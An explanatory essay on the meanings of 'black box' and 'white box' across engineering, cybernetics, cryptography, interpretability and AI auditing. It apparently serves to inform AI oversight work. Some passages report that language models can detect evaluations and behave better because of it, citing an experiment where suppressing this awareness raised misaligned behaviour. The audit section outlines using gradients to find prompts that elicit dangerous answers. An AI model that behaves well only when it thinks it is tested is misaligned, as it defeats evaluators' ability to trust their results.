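# Black Box and White Box: What the Terms Mean for AI Systems and Human Brains

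## Seeing, changing, explaining and designing a system

Engineers, machine learning researchers and neuroscientists sort the systems they study into black boxes and white boxes. Roughly, a system is a black box if the person studying it has access only to its inputs and outputs, and a white box if they also have access to its inner workings. The system may be an electrical circuit, a brain or an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Writers disagree about what counts as access to the inner workings, so some may call a system a black box while others call it a white box.

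Both terms have been applied to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own). In 2025 the news outlet Axios wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that the inner workings of such models are a black box even to the people who create them. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model, has a section called "White-box analyses of model internals". Both were right, because Axios meant that nobody can say in any detail why the model answers as it does, while Anthropic meant that its staff can record the numbers inside the model while it runs. The section includes large-scale monitoring of those numbers.

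The double use matters because Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that AI is easier to control than people, partly because they consider artificial networks white boxes and brains black boxes. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) replied that he was sick of arguing about the two terms and asked everyone to drop them and say directly what they mean. That is good advice, but following it requires a few other terms.

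### Networks and brains

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many short ones, called units. All a unit does is multiply each of its input numbers by a separate weight, add up the products and one further number (the bias), and pass the sum through a simple function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024). The result is the unit's activation. In one example from their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, a unit has weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87, and the function, which in this case squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns that into 0.70.

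Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The network computes new activations for each input it receives, using the same weights every time. Researchers commonly count biases as weights.

Engineers choose the number of layers in a language model, the number of units in each layer and the function that the units apply, but they don't set the weights by hand. The weights start as small random numbers, and a training program adjusts them. The program runs the network on a stretch of text, measures how little probability the network gave to the word that came next, and computes for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The program repeats this method, called gradient descent, over a very long text.

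The basic parts of a brain are living cells called neurons. A neuron receives chemical signals from other neurons on its branches. If the signals change its electric charge past a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse down the long fibre at its other end. The pulse releases chemicals at the synapse, the small junction between one neuron and the next. Learning changes these junctions. According to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?*, in one lasting change the receiving cell puts out more receptors, which makes the connection more effective.

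A weight resembles the strength of a synapse, and an activation resembles a neuron's firing. This comparison goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a device that is either on or off, but the likeness is limited. The neuroscientists in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* point out that real neurons vary enormously in shape and function, that they carry meaning in the pattern and frequency of their signals, and that slower chemicals change how whole regions of the brain work over seconds to minutes. A modern artificial network needs between five and eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify this figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99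 billion. By contrast, anyone who has an artificial network's file can count its weights exactly.

### Four questions, and a fifth

The terms "black box" and "white box" conflate four questions about a system: whether people can see its internals, whether they can change them, whether they can explain them, and whether they designed them.

Seeing a system, in the full sense, means being able to record all its internal values, which is called read access. A researcher running a language model on her own computers has read access to every weight and activation. Nobody has it for a brain. Byrnes notes that even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure them all in real time. Access also depends on the user, since a customer who uses a model through a website sees only the text it returns. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes up the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's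 distinction between two kinds of black box: models too complex for anyone to follow and models their owners keep secret. One program that courts use to estimate whether a person will reoffend is a black box because it is secret. Defendants cannot inspect it, although its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex and its owner could presumably explain it quickly.

Changing a system means being able to set any of its internal values, which is write access. Engineers have write access to a model's weights, through gradient descent, and to its activations while it runs. Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and can behave well for that reason, which makes the results misleading. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* therefore includes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of this awareness. According to *Balancing Rigor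 and Utility*, subtracting one such pattern from the activations raised the model's score for misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. The researchers had to find a pattern that goes along with the awareness, but they did not need to know how the network arrives at it. People can change a good deal in a brain with drugs or electrodes, but they cannot set any chosen value, and Byrnes adds that nobody could perform gradient descent on an entire mouse brain even if they could measure all of it.

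Human understanding of a system's internals here means an explanation that a person can check and then use to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. Byrnes thought in 2023 that if a language model reliably answered a certain prompt with "apple", it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it did not answer "banana". By contrast, if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually thin air, its designers can find out why fairly quickly, and Linux maintainers can often explain an oddity in the operating system within minutes. In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) still said that people do not understand how neural networks work.

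Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, a reply to coverage such as that by Axios, disputes this. It argues that "we know how LLMs work" (LLMs are large language models) and that the only opaque matter is how the model draws particular correlations from its training data. This is partly right, since the arithmetic of each unit is known and a person with enough patience could compute any output of Claude on paper. But if that output were the word "apple", the calculation would not tell her why the model produced it. The arithmetic is common to all such networks, so knowing it does not explain what a particular network does. By that standard, a brain and an artificial network are in a similar position, and Quanta Magazine describes both as close to black boxes.

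A system has a known design if people built it from parts whose functions they had specified beforehand, as they did with the aeroplane and Linux. Nobody designed the brain in this sense. Language models fall in between because, as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A known design usually provides an explanation too, since the plan includes the reason for each part. But designed systems can still be hard to explain, and Byrnes allows that some software bugs take many person-years to understand. Biologists can also explain parts that nobody designed, such as a heart valve.

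The dispute over AI is about a fifth question, whether operators have reliable control, meaning that the system does what they intend, including in situations they did not test. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) divides reliable control into three parts, using a scheme that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means that the system responds safely to unexpected inputs. Specification means that it does "what we mean, not what we say". Assurance means that people can verify that the system is working as intended. An operator has reliable control when the system is robust and well specified, and needs assurance to know this.

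Answering any one of the first four questions does not settle the fifth. A meteorologist can explain a hurricane but cannot change its course. Conversely, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses a view that people can establish that a method is reliable without understanding its inner workings. Byrnes, who is much more worried about AI than Pope and Belrose are, thinks that networks being easy to read and train, or hard to explain, should not by itself make anyone optimistic or pessimistic, and that each fact can only be part of a longer argument.

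### A network small enough to work by hand

All of this is easier to see in a network that fits on one line. Jurafsky and Martin give one, which they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, and the version below is very slightly simpler. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two units in the middle:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

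output = h1 − 2·h2

The function max(0, …) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network has nine weights, one for each of the six connections and a bias for each of the two middle units and the output. Two of the biases are zero. The two inputs give only four cases to work through. The last column shows the output after changing only the weight on h2, from −2 to −1.

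| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output, h1 − 2·h2 | output, h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original network gives 1 when exactly one input is on. The altered network gives 1 when at least one is on.

Read access is complete here because the table lists every activation for every input, and write access is complete too. The network can also be explained. h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 is 1 only if both are on, and the output is the count, minus 2 if h2 is 1. This explanation lets a reader predict the effect of a change before computing the last column. If the count is 2 and the network now subtracts 1 instead of 2, the output must be 1. The design is known as well, because the weights in the textbook example were chosen by hand. The network needs its middle layer. Marvin Minsky and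 Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single simple unit cannot compute "exactly one", because it can only draw a straight line between the inputs it accepts and those it rejects, and no straight line separates these.

Gradient descent could have made the same change using only the right answers and the slope of the error, without the idea that h2 detects a pair. To keep the arithmetic short, we can hold every weight fixed except the weight v on h2. Only the case with both inputs on depends on v, and there the output is 2 + v. The correct output is 1, so the squared error is (v + 1)². At v = −2 the error is 1 and its slope is 2(v + 1) = −2, so raising v lowers the error. With a step of one tenth of the slope, v rises to −1.8 and the error falls to 0.64. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to −1, and after twenty steps in total v is about −1.01.

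This is convenient, but it has a price. Training fixes what the network does on the training cases and leaves open how it does it. Consider a different network, with a single middle unit:

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

The network with one middle unit gives the same answers as the altered network on all four cases in the table, so a tester who looks only at those outputs cannot tell the two apart. Suppose a faulty sensor sends x1 = −1 while x2 is 0. The altered network gives 0, a sensible answer when nothing is on, but the network with one middle unit gives −1. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, which can behave the same way on a test while one relies on features that generalise and another on brittle shortcuts. In the tiny network, anyone who reads the two formulas can foresee the difference.

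Language models have billions of weights. A computer can still print every one, and gradient descent can still adjust them all, but nobody has an equivalent of the sentence "h1 counts the inputs and h2 detects a pair" for a network that size. Nobody can write out the complete table of inputs and outputs either. Two on-off inputs make four rows, but 300 would make about 10 to the power of 90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, described "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". He saw having the weights as a reason for hope, but one undermined by the slow pace of interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what happens inside a model.

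## What the terms mean in engineering

Electrical engineers treated circuits as black boxes before they had a name for it. A telephone company that installs a filter, a circuit that lets some frequencies through and blocks others, needs to know what signal will come out for each signal that goes in. The wiring inside matters much less. In 1921 the German mathematician Franz Breisig analysed circuits in this way, as two-port networks. A two-port network has one pair of terminals for the input and one pair for the output, and engineers describe it only by equations that relate the voltages and currents at those terminals. If the circuit contains nothing but resistors, the equations are

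V1 = a·I1 + b·I2

V2 = b·I1 + c·I2

where V1 and I1 are the voltage and current at the input, and V2 and I2 are those at the output. An engineer who has measured a, b and c can predict how the circuit will behave in any larger apparatus.

An engineer cannot work out the wiring from these three numbers. Suppose a sealed box contains three 1-ohm resistors that meet at a point in the middle, with their other ends connected to the input terminal, the output terminal and a wire that both pairs of terminals share. Another box contains three 3-ohm resistors in a triangle, which connect the input terminal, the output terminal and the shared wire directly to one another. In both boxes, a and c are 2 and b is 1. If an engineer feeds 1 ampere into the input and leaves the output unconnected, she reads 2 volts at the input and 1 volt at the output with either box.

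Arthur Kennelly proposed this swap in 1899, according to Guarnieri's (2021) short history of circuit theory. *Equivalent Circuits of Linear Active Four-Terminal Networks* (1948) credits George Campbell with a much more general proof from 1911. Campbell showed that any circuit with one pair of input terminals, one pair of output terminals and no power source of its own is equivalent, from outside, to a simple network in the shape of a T or a Π. The T is the resistors that meet in the middle, and the Π is the triangle.

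Wilhelm Cauer, another German mathematician, turned this freedom into a method of design. Around 1920 engineers could calculate what certain filters would do, but they had no general way to tell whether a circuit could have the response they wanted or how to build one that did. In his 1926 doctoral thesis, Cauer started from the response and looked for the circuits. He asked which responses a circuit can have, how closely one of these can approximate the response the engineer wants, and which different circuits produce the same response. He also showed how to convert one circuit into another by changing the currents inside while keeping the response the same. In his 1941 book he wrote that solving given equations is less important for an electrical engineer than searching for circuits whose equations have solutions with a desired property.

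*Life and Work of Wilhelm Cauer* (2000), by Cauer's son Emil, Mathis and Pauli, describes his thesis problem as finding the insides of a "black-box". The term is the biographers' own, and it fits only loosely because nothing about Cauer's circuits was hidden, and he could draw every coil and capacitor. An engineer who describes a circuit only by its response chooses to leave out the internals because the job does not depend on them, so the description does not show whether anyone can see inside.

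Seeing inside a circuit of this kind would tell an engineer nearly everything about it. *Formal Realizability Theory—I* (1952), a paper on which circuits are possible, points out that if engineers could observe every current and voltage in a network, a mathematical statement of its performance would amount to its detailed diagram. Engineers can usually explain a small filter from its diagram, which may be why they had little reason to separate seeing a system from explaining it. The distinction matters for language models because people can see a model's internals without being able to explain its behavior.

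### Ashby's sealed box

The name "black box" spread among engineers during the Second World War, when radar laboratories housed amplifiers and filters in black cases. After the war, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, adopted the term. In *Building the Black Box*, the historian Elizabeth Petrick (2020) traces how cyberneticians changed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. It began as an unnamed concept involving inputs and outputs, became a way to represent the human brain digitally, and finally led to white boxes that might replicate black ones.

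The surviving documents fit this order. Breisig and Cauer had the idea but did not call it a black box. According to the index to his journal, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby first considered the theory of the black box on 20 January 1951. He met Norbert Wiener that day, the mathematician whose *Cybernetics* (1948) had given the field its name. Ashby published a chapter on the subject in 1956, and Wiener defined both black and white boxes in 1961.

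The black box chapter of Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) begins with an engineer and a sealed box. She can apply any voltage to the input terminals and observe the output terminals, and from this she must work out what she can about the contents. In practice, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, somebody had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby saw the same problem in a doctor testing a patient with brain damage and in a child learning how a door handle moves a hidden latch.

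The engineer's data are a protocol, a record in time order of what she did and what the box did. Ashby imagines a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the engineer does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 she pushes a switch and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 she presses a button by accident and the box grows 20 degrees hotter. Once she has fixed which inputs and outputs to use, she can get everything there is to learn from outside by rearranging this record. If she knows nothing about the box at the start, she can choose the inputs by throwing a die.

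Ashby then works through a more abstract case. A box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter records 17 steps, sorts them by input and current output, and writes down which output came next.

| Output now | Next output if the input is α | Next output if the input is β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | not observed |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

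Whenever a combination recurred in the protocol, the same output followed. The experimenter can therefore treat the box as a machine and use the table to predict its output. If different outputs had followed the same combination, she could have looked for a variable she had missed, as when a chemist finds that traces of chloride explain his odd results, or settled for predicting averages.

The gap in the table is harder to fill. The box started at g and left it, and no entry in the table leads back to g, so she cannot find out what β would have done there. Ashby calls such states inaccessible. An enemy mine that explodes during an investigation cannot return to its earlier state, and neither can an animal that has learned something. A psychologist works around this by using a new animal of the same species. Someone studying a computer program can do better by reloading a saved copy of the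 same program.

Even a full table would not tell the experimenter how the box works inside. Ashby's example is a box that conducts electricity only when two relays (switches worked by a current) are both on. The simplest such box has two contacts in a row, but Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many different networks can produce any one behaviour. Later theorems define more exactly how much outside tests can reveal.

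Ashby first uses "black box" for a system whose internals people cannot see. Later in the chapter, he applies the term to everything. He writes that even in a bicycle, which seems open to view, nobody sees the forces between the metal's atoms that hold pedal and wheel together, and he concludes that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes". This is true in a sense, but a term that applies to every object does not distinguish a brain from an artificial network. The example is still useful because it shows control without a full explanation. A child can ride the bicycle well knowing only that pressure on the pedals turns the wheels.

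Ashby also saw that access to a system does not always help the observer. He writes that as a system gets larger, eventually either the recording channels cannot carry all the information about it or the observer is overwhelmed by that information. He advised such an observer to stop trying to know the whole system and look for partial knowledge that is complete within itself and sufficient for her purpose. For example, the four rules for whether a product is even or odd, such as that an even number times an odd number is even, are a small part of arithmetic, but they never fail within their own limits. Neuroscientists have the first of Ashby's problems, too few recording channels, while researchers studying a language model have all the information and are overwhelmed by it.

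### Wiener's white box

Wiener gave his definitions in a footnote to the second edition of his book, in 1961, after warning that the terms are "of not very well determined usage". He describes a black box as a piece of apparatus, such as a network with two input and two output terminals, that performs a definite operation on the present and past of the input voltage. We may have no information about the structure that performs the operation. A white box is a similar network that engineers have built to a definite structural plan, to secure a relation between input and output that they determined beforehand.

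Under the second definition, a white box is a system built to a known design, whether or not anyone can look inside it. If a manufacturer builds an amplifier to a plan and seals it in resin so that nobody can open it, the amplifier is still a white box in Wiener's sense. A tangle of wires that nobody planned would not be a white box even if its owner laid every wire out on a table.

Wiener wanted to use white boxes to imitate black ones. An engineer feeds the same random signal into an unknown black box and into several white boxes of known structure. She multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output and averages the product over time. The average determines how much of that white box goes into the imitation.

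This is easiest to follow with simpler signals than the electrical noise that Wiener used. Suppose the input each second is +1 or −1, at random. The black box outputs the larger of the current input x and the previous input p, but the engineer does not know this. She has four white boxes, which output 1 (whatever the input), x, p, and x times p. There are four equally likely combinations of x and p, and the last row of the table shows the averages over them. The "black box" column also applies to the white box that always outputs 1, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

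| x | p | Black box | x × black box | p × black box | x × p × black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The imitation is therefore 0.5 + 0.5x + 0.5p − 0.5xp. For x = 1 and p = −1 this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct, and the formula is also correct in the other three cases. The black box might contain a switch that passes on the larger of two voltages, whereas the imitation multiplies and adds. Wiener wrote that the assembled white boxes would be an "operational equivalent" of the black box, though the internal structure might be vastly different. An engineer who understands her imitation perfectly can predict the black box's output for inputs like those she used and still be wrong about its mechanism.

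Wiener added that feedback devices could make each white box adjust itself to the right level, so that the whole assembly formed itself into a copy of the black box. This is close to how gradient descent trains artificial neural networks. It is unclear whether such a copy counts as a white box. Wiener called the self-adjusting assembly a "multiple white box" and each of its parts a white box. But his definition requires that someone determine the relation between input and output beforehand, and the assembly took that relation from the black box. A language model takes its relation from text in the same way, so it is not a white box by his definition, though it might be by his usage a few lines earlier.

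### Software testing

Programmers use both terms for ways of testing software. Suppose a shop's program should take 10% off orders of 100 euros or more. A black-box tester works only from that rule. She tries orders of 99, 100 and 101 euros, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. A white-box tester reads the program and chooses orders that make every line run.

Either tester can miss what the other finds. If the programmer wrote "more than 100" instead of "100 or more", orders of 50 and 150 euros make every line run and both prices come out right. A white-box tester who stops there misses the mistake, but the black-box tester finds it by trying an order of 100 euros. Now suppose the programmer made orders of exactly 7,313 euros free, to try out the payment page, and forgot to remove the line. The black-box tester is very unlikely to try 7,313, but the white-box tester finds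 the line as soon as she looks for an order that will make it run.

In software testing, the terms describe whether the tester can see the program's code. They apply to the test rather than the program, so one person can test the same program both ways. A white-box tester also needs to understand the code, and she usually can, because programmers know what each part is for and write source code partly for other people to read. Someone who opens a file of a model's weights can see just as much, but won't find a readable line like the one about 7,313 euros.

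### System identification

In system identification, engineers build mathematical models of physical systems from measurements. Here the colour describes the model and depends on where its equations came from. For a white-box model of a heated room, for example, an engineer uses the wall area, the insulation and the heater's power to calculate how fast the room should warm and cool.

For a grey-box model she takes the form of the equation from physics and the numbers from measurements. She knows that a room loses heat in proportion to the difference between the inside temperature T and the outside temperature, so she writes

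T after one hour = T + k·(outside − T) + h

where h counts only when the heater is on. One night it is 0 °C outside, the heater is off and the room cools from 20 °C to 18 °C in an hour, so k is 0.1. Then she turns the heater on, and in the next hour the room warms from 18 °C to 19.2 °C. Without the heater it would have cooled to 16.2 °C, so h is 3. The model now predicts something she has not measured. If the heater stays on and the weather does not change, the room will settle at 30 °C, where it loses 3 degrees an hour and gains 3.

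An engineer building a black-box model assumes no physics. She fits a general formula, such as a neural network, to past records of heater settings and temperatures. The model may predict temperatures very well on ordinary days, but its numbers do not represent the insulation or the heater. If the owner puts in a larger window, the engineer needs new records, whereas one with a white-box model changes the figures for the wall.

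A model counts as a black box or a white box here depending on whether the modeller built it from parts whose meaning she knew in advance. In this sense, a neural network is a black-box model even though she can read all its weights.

### Cryptography

Cryptographers use the terms to describe how much access an attacker has. A cipher encrypts a message using a secret key, which the attacker wants to find. In the usual analysis, she can have messages of her choice encrypted but can't observe the calculation. Cryptographers call this the black-box setting, even though she knows everything about the cipher except the key. A grey-box attacker can also measure, for instance, how much power the device uses while it calculates. A white-box attacker runs the program on her own machine, where she can stop it at any point and read or change any value in memory. Companies that stream films have to worry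 about white-box attackers because the app on a customer's phone must contain some means of decoding the film.

Suppose one step of a cipher adds the secret digit 3 to a digit of the message and keeps only the last digit of the sum, and the next step looks up the result in a public table. If the program stores the 3, a white-box attacker can read it. In 2002 Stanley Chow and three colleagues published a disguised version of AES, a standard cipher, that hid the key inside scrambled lookup tables. In the small example, the program would add 8, which is the key plus a random 5, and the next table would be rearranged to cancel the 5. The attacker would see the 8 but could not tell how much of it is the key.

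She can, however, join the two steps so that the 5 cancels, and then work out the 3 because she knows the public table. The disguised AES had thousands of tables, but in 2004 other cryptographers recovered its key with an attack that also began by combining tables. The attack took about a billion steps, which is little work for a computer.

In the attacker's sense, a white box is a system to which she has full read and write access. She may still be unable to explain what she reads, and the defence depends on keeping her from finding an explanation. The definition doesn't require a known design. The maker of the disguised program followed a plan that the attacker doesn't have, but she would still be a white-box attacker if no plan had ever existed. The amplifier in resin is a white box in Wiener's sense but a black box in the attacker's. A trained neural network on a researcher's own computer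 is a white box in the attacker's sense, although nobody decided in advance what it would do with each input.

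## What the terms mean in machine learning and AI safety

Machine learning researchers use the terms in two ways. In work on explanation, a black box is a model that people cannot understand. In work on testing, it is a model whose tester has access only to the inputs and outputs.

### Models that people cannot explain

In 2016, many papers called their models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that some of these papers called a model transparent if people could understand it and a black box if they could not. He then distinguished three possible meanings of transparency.

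The strictest is that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a short decision tree, a model that asks one question after another:

If the applicant's income is below 30,000 euros, refuse.

Otherwise, if her debts are above 10,000 euros, refuse.

Otherwise, accept.

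Anyone can work through this in seconds. Each part also has an obvious meaning, a property Lipton calls decomposability. His third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. For models that multiply each input by a weight and add the results, researchers can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton wrote that researchers had no such guarantee for deep networks, which have many layers.

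A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million end points, so nobody can hold all of it in her head. But each applicant passes through only 20 questions, and a clerk could read them out to her. Lipton concluded that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues disagree in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020). They count any tree as interpretable if its inputs mean something to people. They also count the Linux source code as interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer. The dispute is about whether a person must be able to grasp the whole model or only the part she asks about. A large language model does badly by either standard, although researchers can now explain some of its parts.

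Lipton wants explanations because a model can predict well and still be dangerous to use. One model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it, and the prediction would have stopped being true.

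People have none of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. They can give reasons for a decision afterwards, but he points out that the process that produces the reasons may be different from the one that produced the decision. He therefore describes human brains as black boxes too.

### Secrecy, ignorance and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine ‘thinks’* (2016) gives three reasons why systems such as spam filters and credit scoring can be opaque. A company or state may keep the system secret, the people looking at it may lack the technical knowledge, or it may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. A court order could end the secrecy and a programming course could teach the missing knowledge, but neither would help with complexity.

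Rudin's distinction between secret models and models too complex to follow leaves out ignorance. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts and hospitals should avoid both kinds of black box and use models that people can read from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, the secret program that courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It takes more than 130 factors into account. A computer given data from Broward County, Florida, found three rules that do about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for

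- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

A judge reading these rules can see that they ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long forms also lead to more mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of 130-answer forms will contain at least one error.

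Many researchers prefer to keep the black box, train a second, simpler model to imitate it, and offer the imitation as an explanation. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise nobody would need the original. Even an imitation that nearly always matches the original may use different information. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not use race. Wiener's copy of a black box could likewise match the original while working differently inside.

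*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues in reply that an inexact explanation can still be useful. It cites a study of radiologists who looked for lung lesions with the help of an AI system. The teams were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A doctor may need only a hint about where to look, but a defendant who wants to contest a score needs to know what it depends on.

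Rudin's case for simple models is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of offences, where she found little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. She accepts that deep networks have done much better than older methods on images, but thinks researchers can make some of those networks more readable without losing accuracy. No known short list of rules can replace a language model.

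### How a network learns and what it learns

People may fail to understand how a network learns or what it has learned. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* attributes this distinction between two kinds of opacity to the philosopher Florian Boge, who drew it in 2022. Hatherley and colleagues use a similar distinction from Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the weights, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why the model gives a certain output for a certain input.

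The pneumonia model shows the difference between knowing what a model learned and knowing why, although people worked out both in this case. It learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the model predicted a lower risk for these patients might think asthma itself was protective.

The method for training a network is simple, but how the network learns can still be opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) says there is nothing mysterious about how people train networks, and that students often write a training program in their first course. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) holds that even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand how a network learns. Both can be right, because the rule for changing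 one weight fits on a line, but training applies it to billions of weights over and over. Hatherley and colleagues add that tiny changes to the data, including its order, can affect the result. Someone who knows the rule and the data therefore can't work out in her head what the network will become, and a record of every training step wouldn't give her an explanation either.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls language models opaque in principle as well as in practice. Opacity in principle is a much stronger claim, because the fact that nobody has fully explained a network does not prove that nobody could.

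The philosopher Vincent Müller, in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and distinguishes three degrees. When a bank's system refuses a customer, for example, the opacity is shallow if she does not know why but the bank could find out. It is standard if the bank's own experts do not know either, and deep if nobody could possibly know.

Müller's example of deep opacity concerns data rather than networks. If a hospital publishes patients' records without their names, it can read every entry and still cannot promise that the patients will stay anonymous, because someone might identify them by combining the records with other files or by using methods that nobody has invented yet. So a network that is too complex to explain is not automatically deeply opaque in Müller's sense. But a company that publishes a model's weights faces a similar uncertainty,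 because it cannot know everything that other people will get the model to do.

### What a tester may touch

In AI safety, the terms often describe how much access a tester has to a system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes them from security and software testing and applies them to audits, which are structured checks of an AI system's risks. An auditor with black-box access can choose inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (the slopes that gradient descent uses), and also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

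Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in every 1,000 tries. Its dangerous answers begin with "First" and its refusals begin with "Sorry". A tester who sees only outputs and tries 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing the dangerous answer. If the company also shows her the probability of each possible next word, she can see after a single request that "First" has a probability of 0.001. With gradients, she could compute which changes to the request raise that probability and search for a wording that makes the dangerous answer likely. By fine-tuning the model, she could check whether a little extra training brings out an ability it normally doesn't show. She could do all of this without being able to explain why the model answers as it does.

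Casper and colleagues add two more categories. Auditors have "de facto white-box" access if they can run any calculation on the model but cannot copy its weights. This would let a company open a model to auditors with less risk of theft. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as its source code, the results of its own tests and its training data, which an auditor might not know even with access to every weight.

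Other writers define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, includes the training data in white-box access. Its typical grey-box investigator works for a firm that uses another company's model. She has records of users' prompts and the model's answers, but no access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would call this black-box access plus some outside-the-box information. So "grey-box access" in a report may or may not mean that the tester saw inside the model.

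*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, which combine black-, grey- or white-box access with minimal, substantial or comprehensive information about the model. It also discusses how much time testers get. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would limit what they could do with any kind of access. Companies have reasons to be careful about giving access, since even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size.

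According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit and says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for language models, which can behave differently when they detect a test.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, the Code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Charnock and colleagues report that, under the Code, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but that the Code does not specify what this means. It could mean best practice, the state of the art, or something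 more innovative. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two of the Code's appendices as requiring "adequate access", with activations, gradients, chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and the scores behind the word probabilities as examples. On these accounts, the Code mentions kinds of access well beyond inputs and outputs but does not specify which ones an evaluator must get in a given case.

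### Where the two senses disagree

The bank could offer its loan tree as a web service, where an applicant enters her income and debts and gets back "accept" or "refuse". The table compares this tree with an open-weight language model, whose weights anyone can download, and a closed one, whose developer keeps the weights private. The last column shows whether people could explain each model if they could see all of it.

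| Model and person | What she can reach | By access | By explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan tree, applicant | Decisions only | Black box | White box |
| Open-weight language model, anyone who downloads it | All weights, activations and gradients | White box | Black box |
| Closed language model, user | The model's replies | Black box | Black box |
| Closed language model, developer | All internals and the training data | White box | Black box |

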